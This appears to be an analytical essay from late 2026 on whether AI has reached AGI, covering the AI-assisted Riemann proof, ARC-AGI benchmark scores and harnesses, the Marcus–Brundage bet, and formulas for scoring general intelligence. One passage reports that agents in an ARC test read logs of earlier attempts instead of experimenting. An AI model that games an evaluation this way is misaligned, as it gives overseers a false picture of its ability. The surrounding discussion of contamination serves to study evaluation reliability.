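Two days after Levent Alpöge released the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Marcus (2026) called it "truly, genuinely amazing" in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, but explained why he did not think it meant AGI had arrived. Alpöge and Claude had used Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof, and mathlib, a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people had built over several years. With tools like these, a model can check at once whether a step is valid and try again if it isn't. Marcus thinks they would be of little value in biology, business or robotics, where few questions have answers that a program can verify.

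Many important decisions outside mathematics can't be judged quickly. A manager may need a year to find out whether she hired the right person, and she never finds out how the rejected candidates would have done. A system that learns mainly from quick, definite feedback has little to learn from in such cases.

Marcus also compares the proof with Deep Blue's victory at chess, which led to little else. That comparison is weak because people also use Claude to write programs and draft letters. He was more careful in October, when OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), he wrote that the unreleased system behind them might be a real step toward AGI or might have no generality at all, and that OpenAI had disclosed too little for anyone to tell.

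Some direct evidence comes from work without a checker, though not much of it is recent. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher asked Claude Opus 4.5, a model well behind those of late 2026, to analyse data and write an article about it. The article looked fine at first but was "off" in style and accuracy, and the researcher would rather have rewritten it from scratch. *Hurtling through 2026*, a check on one forecaster's predictions, used two newer models, Sol and Fable, as judges. Both judged that AI could not yet turn a one-paragraph prompt into an original text adventure with ten hours of play as good as an admired human-made one. It is odd to rely on models' judgement when that judgement is in question, but the verdict at least did not favour AI. Together with the rejected research papers that Kapoor and colleagues reported, this evidence suggests that the gap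 remains wide.

### Original ideas and the 1911 test

Hassabis wants a machine that can come up with important conjectures as well as prove existing ones. AI can play Go at world-champion level, but in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he asks whether it could have *invented* the game. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from the same company, explains what might be missing by distinguishing three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds patterns in examples, deduction works out what follows from given premises, and abduction invents a hypothesis that would explain what we observe. Zahavy argues that AI has mastered induction and is quickly mastering deduction, but has no mechanism for abduction. His main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity, which could not have come from compressing a large body of data because there was so little data.

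Hassabis has turned the same example into a test. A developer would train a system only on what people knew by 1911, then see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reports that he would accept success as AGI, and *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) also describes the proposal. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version that would also use other known breakthroughs.

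The test has the great advantage that the system could not have memorised the answer. But a 1911 cutoff makes the test easier, because part of the "jump" would already be in the training text. Einstein had suggested in 1907 that gravity and acceleration are locally equivalent, and in 1911 he published a prediction that gravity bends light. The examiners would also know the answer, and could give much of it away just by asking the system to think about gravity.

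Even without such hints, keeping the answer from an agent is hard. ARIA (2026), a British research agency, tests whether AI agents can work out the hidden rules of simulated worlds. In early runs, some agents looked through logs of previous attempts instead of experimenting.

Almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed the 1911 test, so failing it would not show that a system was below human level. Passing would be very strong evidence of originality, but the system might still be unable to keep a firm's accounts accurately for a year. Hassabis's willingness to accept the test as a test for AGI is therefore hard to reconcile with his own definition, which requires all human cognitive abilities.

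Events since January have weakened Zahavy's claim. In October, an internal Claude model found an algorithm for 3-SAT that used a new method, and no human supplied the core idea. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) describes ten days in November in which AI helped produce a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity and a proposed definition of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics. Proposing how to describe nature is closer to abduction than proving an old conjecture is.

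The claim that AI cannot have original ideas is no longer plausible, at least in mathematics and theoretical computer science. But VentureBeat notes that people still decide what to work on and supply the initial strategies, and Marcus argues that a real AGI would not have needed Alpöge to guide it. He added that he had not heard of any new techniques or concepts from the Riemann proof, but after two days it was too early to tell.

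### Physical skill

Physical ability is the oldest gap on the list. AGI Society names seven areas in which researchers have evaluated Astra, from reasoning and browsing to cybersecurity and professional work, none of which requires a body. The results therefore provide almost no evidence about whether Astra could control a robot that cooks dinner in an unfamiliar kitchen.

AGI Society also points to research comparing the crash rates of Waymo's self-driving cars with those of human drivers. The cars show that a machine can acquire a difficult physical skill, but Waymo had to develop that skill specially, and Chollet does not count skill acquired this way as intelligence. Whether the physical gap matters depends on why someone cares about AGI. Intelligence may not require a body, but a machine that can only give advice about fitting pipes cannot replace a plumber.

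### The ten tasks

Marcus and Miles Brundage set out their ten tasks in a bet dated 30 December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. He staked $20,000 for charity against Marcus's $2,000, odds that reflected his confidence at the time. They left out physical tasks because progress in hardware is hard to predict and Brundage had paid less attention to robotics.

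| Level the bet describes | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film and discuss its plot and characters; do the same for a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventions; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Human experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description |
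| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-standard books; write Oscar-standard screenplays; make Nobel-standard discoveries; convert published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check |

The tasks can't be split among ten completely separate systems, though some tailoring is allowed. The judges can count a task that nobody has tried if they think AI could do it with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

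Marcus forecast that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of 2025, according to *2025 in AI predictions*. On the day Astra was released, he wrote in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026) that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of them. *Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived Following OpenAI's Astra Release*, a second-hand account, says he gave Astra credit for one or two a few days later.

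The number is probably higher now. Astra had already shown that it could master small new games. AGI Society reports that Astra also formalised and verified a proof about the equations of fluid flow, which a stronger OpenAI model had produced. The last task requires this kind of work, although under a later clarification it requires 20 successes out of 20 papers from different areas. The 3-SAT algorithm could reasonably count as a Nobel-standard discovery, if computer science is eligible. A generous judge might therefore accept three tasks, which is still well short of eight.

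Eight is also a very high bar for human-level intelligence, since hardly anyone alive could reach it. A system that did everything on the list expected of ordinary adults and experts would complete only six tasks, and would still need two of the feats that stretch the most proficient people. Success would therefore be stronger evidence that AI is general than failure would be that it isn't.

### The weakest link

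One or two gaps can matter a great deal, even when the other abilities are strong, because the parts of a job depend on each other. If a night nurse diagnosed better than any doctor and spoke forty languages but could not remember which patients had taken their medicine, the hospital would still need another nurse on the ward. With four of five required abilities perfect and the fifth missing, she would score 80% on average but could not do the job.

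In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a model of production that multiplies the qualities of the separate tasks instead of adding them, so one complete failure makes the whole product worthless. He named it after the O-ring, the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. If most jobs are like this, a machine could improve enormously at what it already does well and still replace hardly anyone until it acquires the abilities it lacks.

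One reply is that no individual has every human ability either. Einstein, for example, lacked Mozart's ability to compose. This is a strong objection to Hassabis's definition if it requires one machine to match both men at their best. It is a weaker objection to the demand for lasting learning, because nearly every adult learns from experience, and an employee who forgot each day's work overnight would soon lose the job.

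Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, takes a middle position that avoids this problem. His "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that can also match exceptional human achievements, such as a new theory in physics or a great piece of music. A machine could reach Minimal AGI without passing the 1911 test or writing a Pulitzer-standard book, but it would have to learn on the job and recognize when a task is beyond its abilities, since we expect that of ordinary people.

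Legg's standard is close to the one Chen and colleagues use, but they think current models already meet theirs. Their standard requires a system to do *almost* all the cognitive tasks a person can do, so they can treat continual learning as an exception. Someone who thinks continual learning is essential to most jobs will reach the opposite conclusion from the same test results.

### Working around the gaps

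Tools can fill some of the gaps when the missing ability is easy to separate from the rest of the job. For example, a hospital could give a forgetful nurse a reliable electronic chart. Judgement is much harder to separate, because someone has to decide when to use a tool and whether to trust the result.

If a person fills the remaining gaps, the machine has not replaced everyone, but it may still replace most of a team. If one experienced nurse could supervise machines that did the work of ten nurses, the weakest-link argument would explain why she kept her job, but her nine colleagues could still lose theirs.

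AI can also transform parts of life while it still lacks some abilities. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, calls Astra only "proto-AGI" because it has not shown open-ended invention or robust intelligence across the full range of real life, but thinks such a system can still make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete. Once a machine can write a take-home essay, the essay is poor evidence of what a pupil knows, even if the machine has no memory of the assignment the next day.

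Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could wipe out humanity, sees a much greater danger. He expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Marcus also thinks AI is strongest where its results can be checked, but he finds that reassuring because so much of the world can't be checked that way. Parts of AI research can be, since a program can measure whether new code runs faster. Choosing which experiments are worth running is harder to test, so how far Yudkowsky's warning holds depends partly on how much of that choosing people still have to do.

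## Whether passing benchmarks shows general ability

In 2019, François Chollet argued that researchers should measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns, and he published a set of visual puzzles for doing so. The puzzles grew into ARC-AGI, the series that Greg Brockman cited on the day of Astra's release. AI systems now have very high scores on all three versions, so the series is a good case for asking what such scores show.

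### Three versions of ARC-AGI

Each task in ARC-AGI-1 usually has three to five pairs of small coloured grids. A hidden rule, such as filling every closed shape with yellow, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every square right. Each task has a different rule, and none requires language or schooling.

Chollet designed the puzzles to expose systems that could only repeat what they had learned in training, and for years the puzzles did this well. Developers scaled up their basic language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best systems of any kind still scored only about 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the paper on the second version. General chatbots did far worse. In a statement quoted by Willison (2024), Chollet said it had taken four years to get from 0% with GPT-3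 to 5% with GPT-4o. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. It was one of the first models to reason at length before answering, and ARC Prize (2025) credits the benchmark with identifying when such systems arrived.

The second version kept the format. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*, one aim was to make the tasks harder to solve by brute force, in which a computer tries huge numbers of possible rules. ARC Prize also tested the tasks on people, and every task was solved by at least two of them. The winner of the 2025 contest scored only 24%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported that the first two versions were effectively saturated by the time the third came out in March 2026, largely because developers had built better software around the models.

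ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with 135 small games. At each step, the player gets a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). The games come without instructions, so the player has to work out what the shapes are and how to win. For example, a player might press a key, see a block slide left, and guess that the block has to reach a door.

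| Version | Launched | What its designers wanted to expose | Early AI score | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Inability to work out a rule that was not in the training data | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | About five years, until o3 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Reliance on brute-force search | 24% (2025 contest winner) | About a year |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Inability to explore, find a goal and plan without instructions | 0.51% (best model at launch) | Under six months, until Astra |

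### One model, two scores

ARC Prize scores the games by comparing the number of actions a system takes on each level with a baseline from people playing for the first time. A system gets 100% only if it completes every level of every game in no more actions than the baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average human tester scored only 48%.

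Astra's scores of 62.7% and 99.9% come from two harnesses that differ mainly in memory. The standard one keeps only the model's notes, so working in it is a bit like playing a long board game when you forget your plans after every move and have to rely on a notepad. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses long conversations.

ARC Prize ran both harnesses at several settings for how much the model reasons:

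| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |

More reasoning greatly raised Astra's score with the standard harness, and cut the cost because Astra needed fewer actions, but it made almost no difference with the adapter. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with reasoning switched off. With the standard harness, Astra probably spent much of the extra reasoning rederiving what it had already worked out.

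OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when its model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. At the time, the harness threw away Sol's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so Sol lost both its plans and its early moves. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products, one to keep the reasoning and one to summarise long conversations. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote only a sixth as much text.

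The higher score is the fairer comparison with a person, since people remember what they were thinking a minute ago. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts such settings if the developer did not design them for ARC-AGI-3, every customer can use them, and the testers clearly report the settings and cost. But the lower score is also relevant to AGI, because models usually rely on notes in place of lasting learning.

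Astra beat the median tester on 96% of levels, but EconoTimes (2026) noted that this result comes from the run with the adapter, and it measures only the number of actions. ARC Prize estimates that the electricity a human brain uses costs less than a tenth of a cent per game, while Astra's cheapest run in the table cost over $17,000. The comparison isn't quite fair to Astra, because hiring a person costs far more than the electricity their brain uses, but it shows that efficiency depends on whether one counts actions or money.

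Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which exaggerates the progress because the two models used different harnesses. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in two months, which is still an enormous gain.

### The results of December 2026

By late November several models had caught up. ARC Prize's running table, *Results*, lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72% on ARC-AGI-3. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the standard-harness scores that ARC Prize released with its annual contest results on 4 December. Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8%, compared with 97.5% when it uses an adapter.

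ARC-AGI-3 is saturated with the adapter harness but not with the standard one. These three models score within three points of each other with the adapter, but their standard scores are more than 30 points apart, and Fable 5.2 moves ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. The standard scores are more useful for choosing a model for work that depends on good notes.

The contest itself tests something different, because entries must run offline. Four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%, up from the previous year's 24%. In the ARC-AGI-3 contest, Tufa Labs came first with 72.56%, and nobody won the $700,000 grand prize.

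### What the score belongs to

A score can describe a model, a model with its harness, or everything a company's systems can do together. People who announce AGI rarely say which they mean.

Nobody can test a model entirely on its own, because the model needs software to receive the game and send back moves. The standard harness comes closest to doing so, since it adds little and is the same for all models. The adapter adds memory but does not help the model decide what to do.

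Some harnesses add much more than that. Zeng and colleagues built one called Schema, in which the model must write the rules of each game as a computer program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. In July, two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, together scored about 99% on the public games using Schema, without any change to the models themselves. Opus played first, Fable 5 replayed the games on which Opus had scored below 80, and the better score counted. Much of the credit for the 99% belongs to the people who devised the method.

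Astra's result is more impressive in this respect. ARC Prize saw it turn unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and develop its own shorthand to track them, much as Schema had forced other models to do. A system that finds a good method for itself is more likely to handle a new problem that nobody has built a harness for.

The third possibility is to add up what all of a company's systems can do. AGI Society warned against this in its review of Astra, because a stronger OpenAI model had produced the proof about fluid flow that Astra only formalised and checked. If a company linked its systems so that each job went to the right one, customers might reasonably treat the whole as a single AI. But then testers should test the linked system, since it can fail at choosing the right tool or combining the results.

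### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

ARC Prize said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the benchmark would not prove that a system was AGI. Its definition of AGI covers any skill a person can learn, while each game in the benchmark has a definite goal and fixed rules. The same action in the same position always has the same result, which is rarely true when negotiating or treating a patient.

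ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published in May, called the benchmark a "lowest common denominator" of novelty, ambiguity, planning and adaptation, which real tasks also demand. A system with general ability should therefore be able to pass it, but passing is not enough to show general ability.

Results from earlier versions of the series support this caution. Inkling 2 Small, a Thinking Machines model, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, close to Claude Sonnet 5.5's 83.9%. On ARC-AGI-3, Inkling scores 2.55% and Sonnet 72.44%. ARC Prize's table doesn't specify the harness for each score, so Inkling may have had a worse one. But OpenAI's better settings only tripled Sol's score, while Sonnet's score is 28 times Inkling's. Inkling's high score on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles evidently did not mean that it could learn a game in ARC-AGI-3.

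### Why scores can be too high

The best-known reason to doubt that a high benchmark score shows general ability is contamination, which happens when test questions or answers get into a model's training data. The model can then reproduce an answer without solving the problem. ARC Prize keeps some of its tasks secret for this reason, but testing a commercial model means sending the tasks to the company's servers, which risks exposing them. ARC Prize's contest avoids this risk because the entries run offline.

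Keeping the tasks secret does not stop a model from becoming familiar with the type of task. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes newer forms of contamination. In one case, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think received a grid of numbers and correctly translated them into ARC's colours, although the instructions had not mentioned colours or ARC. The model must have seen many similar tasks, though this doesn't show that it had seen the secret ones.

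Developers can also train directly for a test. OpenAI trained o3 on ARC's public practice tasks, which ARC Prize allows. The Nvidia team that won the 2025 contest generated many artificial puzzles and trained a fairly small model on them. In 2026 a model trained from scratch with 76 million parameters, about a fiftieth the size of Nvidia's, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Nobody would expect a model that small to plan a holiday or explain a contract. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) criticized the general practice of optimizing for benchmarks in its title.

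Training for a test can be legitimate, as when a medical student learns anatomy by studying for the anatomy exam. It becomes a problem when a system can improve its score without getting better at what the test is supposed to measure. Comparing scores on public and secret tasks is one way to look for this. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the secret ones, though the public games may be easier.

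Even a clean test can overstate general ability because of which tasks it includes. Its designers need answers they can mark quickly and consistently, so they leave out work that takes weeks or on which good judges disagree. If AI is better at tasks that are easy to mark, as much of the evidence suggests, its average across benchmarks will be higher than its average across everything people do. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two with the best overall benchmark results, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on real tasks from its office.

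### Why scores can be too low

Sol's 7.8%, by contrast, understated its ability. By July it had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, an old problem in the mathematics of networks, yet it seemed unable to get far in games that untrained people could play. Much of the difficulty came from the harness. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March and every leading model scored below 1%, its creators thought this showed how far AI was from human adaptability. Four months later, models that were hardly newer scored 99% on the public games using Schema. The March models were bad at learning such games unaided, but a system that could learn them was much closer than people would have guessed from the scores.

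A spending limit can similarly affect a model's score. o3 scored 75.7% or 87.5% depending on how much computing ARC Prize let it use, so neither figure alone defines the model's ability.

Questions can also be faulty. If five of a test's hundred official answers are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly will score 95%, and one that scores 100% has probably seen the answers. ARC Prize's own table may contain a small example. Ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic share the top score on ARC-AGI-1, 98.5%. They might share a weakness, but a puzzle with an ambiguous rule or a mistaken answer is at least as likely an explanation.

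Contamination can inflate a score and a bad harness can lower one, but these errors do not cancel out, because the first casts doubt on high scores and the second on low ones. A low score from a good harness, or a high score on tasks that nobody could have trained for, is much stronger evidence.

### When a benchmark did predict new work

Mathematics has the best example of a high score that meant something outside the test. Epoch AI's FrontierMath requires exact answers to unpublished problems, and mathematicians wrote its Tier 4 problems to be as hard as research. When Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). Fourteen months later, Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version.

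In September, a sceptic could have suspected that the models had somehow trained for the test. That became very hard to believe in the autumn, when AI systems disproved the standard assumption about 3-SAT and, with Levent Alpöge's guidance, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Both problems were open, so the models could not have been trained on their solutions.

However, Anthropic's systems found those two proofs, while OpenAI's Astra scored the 97.6%. The benchmark result was therefore a sign that the methods several companies were using had become good enough for research mathematics, rather than a prediction of what one particular model would do.

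The test was also similar to the real work, since Tier 4 problems and open problems both need long chains of exact reasoning in the same subject, and someone can check the results. According to Faisal, ARC Prize argues that ARC-AGI-3 and the famous proofs draw on the same abilities to find a goal, plan, remember and explore. This may be true, but the timing is weak evidence for it, because nearly everything else about the models improved in the same few months as the scores and the proofs. A better test would compare models with similar mathematics scores to see whether those that do better at ARC-AGI-3's games also do better at an unrelated new task, such as running a small shop.

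### Moving the goalposts

When a machine passes a famous test, critics tend to say that the test never measured real intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that programs able to beat anyone at chess would be generally intelligent. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, people decided that chess was only calculation. GPT-4.5 passed a version of the Turing test in 2025, but few people concluded that it could think. Now that models have mastered three versions of ARC-AGI, ARC Prize is preparing a fourth. People who believe that AGI has arrived can fairly ask whether any result would satisfy the critics.

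The usual reply is that these tests mattered only as proxies. Each was easy to measure and seemed to require general intelligence, and researchers learned something when it failed as a proxy. Deep Blue showed that fast search is enough for chess. The Turing test turned out to reward convincing small talk. Making models bigger was not enough for ARC-AGI-1, and o3 then showed that reasoning at length made a large difference.

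Both sides have a point, and a little probability theory shows where each is right. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system has general ability. They believe that a general system would pass a certain test 90% of the time, and a specialised one 30% of the time. The system passes:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) ≈ 43%

They should now be more than twice as confident. If they later find out that specialised systems pass 80% of the time, the same result means much less:

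(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 22%

Critics can therefore legitimately downgrade a test after a machine has passed it, but only if they have a reason. The best reason is a system that passes the test and plainly lacks general ability. Deep Blue is such a system for chess, and the specialised contest entries come close to being one for ARC-AGI-2. A critic who dismisses a result without any such example is retreating from a standard they had accepted. Even when there is an example, the result is usually still some evidence of general ability, and someone who has confidently predicted failure several times and been wrong each time should trust their next prediction less.

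Commitments made in advance also help to distinguish honest revision from repeatedly raising the standard to avoid conceding. ARC Prize has a fairly good record here. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), it promised to keep its grand prize open until somebody produced an efficient open-source system that scored 85%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* changed the rule for 2026 so that the top score would win even if it was below 85%, because this was the contest's last year. The change made no difference, since four teams passed 85%. The ten-task bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage is stricter still, with a date, a pass mark and money at stake.

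People who announce AGI should also set their criteria beforehand. Brockman had set none, so he too could choose his criteria after he knew the results.

A series of tests also needs an end point. When ARC Prize (2025) launched the second version, it said it would consider AGI achieved once nobody could find any more tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. By that standard, a new version doesn't move the goalposts, because the goal was always to run out of such tasks. The weakness is that people may fail to find a task because they didn't look hard enough, or may keep finding odd tasks that hardly matter.

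ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, could depart from that standard. According to Faisal, it will concern the "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas, not only the use of known ones. If the tasks are small inventions that an ordinary tester can manage in a few minutes, such as finding a new use for a tool, the old definition still holds. If they require the originality of a good scientist, ARC Prize will have replaced a test that untrained people can pass with one that most would fail, and failing it would no longer show that an AI was below human level.

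## Whether general intelligence can be scored with one number

Every version of ARC-AGI tests a narrow range of abilities, so even a perfect score leaves most of human cognition untested. An obvious remedy is to test many abilities and combine the results into a grade or a percentage. People could then ask how close a system is to AGI instead of arguing about whether AGI has arrived.

### From levels to a percentage

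Google DeepMind's 2023 AGI levels grade a system's performance and generality separately, so a chess program can be rated superhuman but narrow. This stops people from mistaking a spectacular result in one field for progress towards breadth. But Google DeepMind did not specify which tasks to test. In 2026 it added a framework of ten cognitive dimensions, which makes it clearer what testers should cover. To reach a single verdict, they still have to decide how to combine the ten results.

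*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) had already proposed one way of doing this. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. According to Todd, it builds on DeepMind's 2023 paper and replaces that paper's vague range of tasks with a list of ten abilities. Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus. Forrester was referring to this definition when it accused Marcus of moving the goalposts to his ten tasks.

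The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition, which psychologists developed by applying factor analysis to over a century of test results. Factor analysis groups tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. The theory puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as scanning a map quickly, at the bottom. Most major clinical intelligence tests now follow it. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) compares the ten abilities with a standard list of sixteen broad ones and finds that Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory abilities.

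Each of the ten is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 is AGI.

| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Predict what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a geometry problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
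| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Decide whether two rhythms are the same | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Choose the larger of two numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
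| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

These scores date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published one for a 2026 model. The project's website lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, from November 2026, still used the 2025 figures. Newer models would probably score higher. Hendrycks and colleagues count ARC-AGI's puzzles as on-the-spot reasoning, where GPT-5 lost three points, and Astra would presumably earn most of those. That alone would raise the total only to about 60.

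Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, another scale, combines many benchmarks and includes newer models. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Claude Fable 5 scored about 162 in June 2026. But the index compares models with each other and has no reference score for a well-educated adult, so nobody can convert its results into an AGI score.

The ten-ability list has an advantage over most definitions. Aguilera Briones points out that psychologists fixed its structure in advance, so a developer cannot pass by choosing the subjects in which its system excels. But the list requires a system only to cover many areas, not to carry a skill over to new conditions, which is what Chollet cares about most. Scoring also involves judgement, because Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks and give examples but provide no fixed set of questions. They expect different graders to reach somewhat different totals.

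GPT-5's score of 57 does not mean that AI had covered 57% of the distance to AGI. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, suggest that GPT-5 was about halfway there and that the rest would come mostly from ordinary research and engineering. Khoja, one of the 33 authors, later gave a 50% chance of a score of at least 95 by the end of 2028. But none of the 30 points gained between GPT-4 and GPT-5 came from storing new memories, where both models scored zero. A system can't reach 95 without at least half marks in that area, so the forecast depends on progress there.

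### How the formula decides the verdict

Imagine a system that scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on long-term memory storage. Three common ways of summarising its results give:

arithmetic mean: (9 × 100 + 0) ÷ 10 = 90

geometric mean: (100^9 × 0)^(1/10) = 0

minimum: 0

Hendrycks and colleagues use the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of the ten scores. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero, much as one failed task can ruin the whole product in Kremer's O-ring model. The minimum is the lowest score. A system with one zero and high scores on everything else is nearly AGI by the arithmetic mean but scores zero by the other two formulas.

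The next comparison is between the uneven system, as its memory improves, and an even system that scores 80 on everything. A fourth formula, the harmonic mean, divides ten by the sum of one over each score and is stricter than the geometric mean.

| System | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, 80 on everything | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Uneven, memory at 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
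| Uneven, memory at 1 | 90.1 | 63.1 | 9.2 | 1 |
| Uneven, memory at 10 | 91 | 79.4 | 52.6 | 10 |
| Uneven, memory at 50 | 95 | 93.3 | 90.9 | 50 |

The uneven system always scores higher on the arithmetic mean and lower on the minimum. On the other two measures, which system scores higher depends on how good the uneven system's memory is. More testing would not settle which system is more general, because everyone already agrees on the scores.

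Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets brilliance in one area make up for complete failure in another. He uses a family of formulas that includes all four above:

(average of score^p)^(1/p)

The generalized mean is the arithmetic mean when p = 1, the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and the harmonic mean when p = −1. As p falls without limit, it approaches the lowest score. Fourati averages the results for every p between −1 and 1, which lowers a system's total unless it scores equally in every area. In the version of the framework he used, GPT-5 falls from 58 to 24 and GPT-4 from 27 to 7. The imaginary system with no memory would drop from 90 to about 38.

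This is a reasonable compromise, but it also involves choices, such as the range from −1 to 1 and how to handle zeros. Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number so that the formula still works, which is why he reports a geometric mean of 16 for GPT-5 when the true figure is 0. Replacing the zero with 1 point out of 100 would have given about 39, and no memory test is precise enough to justify a difference that large.

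He also finds it encouraging that 24 is closer than 58 to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% to 18% depending on the version. But percentages on different scales can be close by coincidence, and the best models have since scored above 80% on ARC-AGI-2.

A strict formula also gives odd results for people. A mathematician who has been deaf from birth would score little or nothing on auditory processing. Taking the minimum would therefore give her almost no general intelligence. Taking the arithmetic mean would give her a score of around 90, the same as an otherwise able person with amnesia so severe that he could not live alone. These two people differ enormously in what they can do unaided, but any formula that treats the ten abilities alike would give them about the same score. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a system with a score of 90 and no memory would be badly impaired,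 and they recommend publishing the whole profile along with the total.

### Choosing the weights

Giving memory more weight than hearing would require someone to decide how much more. Reynolds (2025) criticises equal weights in *From Checklists to Clusters* because a system can earn 9 points for speed even if it retains nothing from one session to the next. The weights within the ten abilities seem even stranger. Planning is worth 1 point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, and a natural-sounding voice is worth 3.

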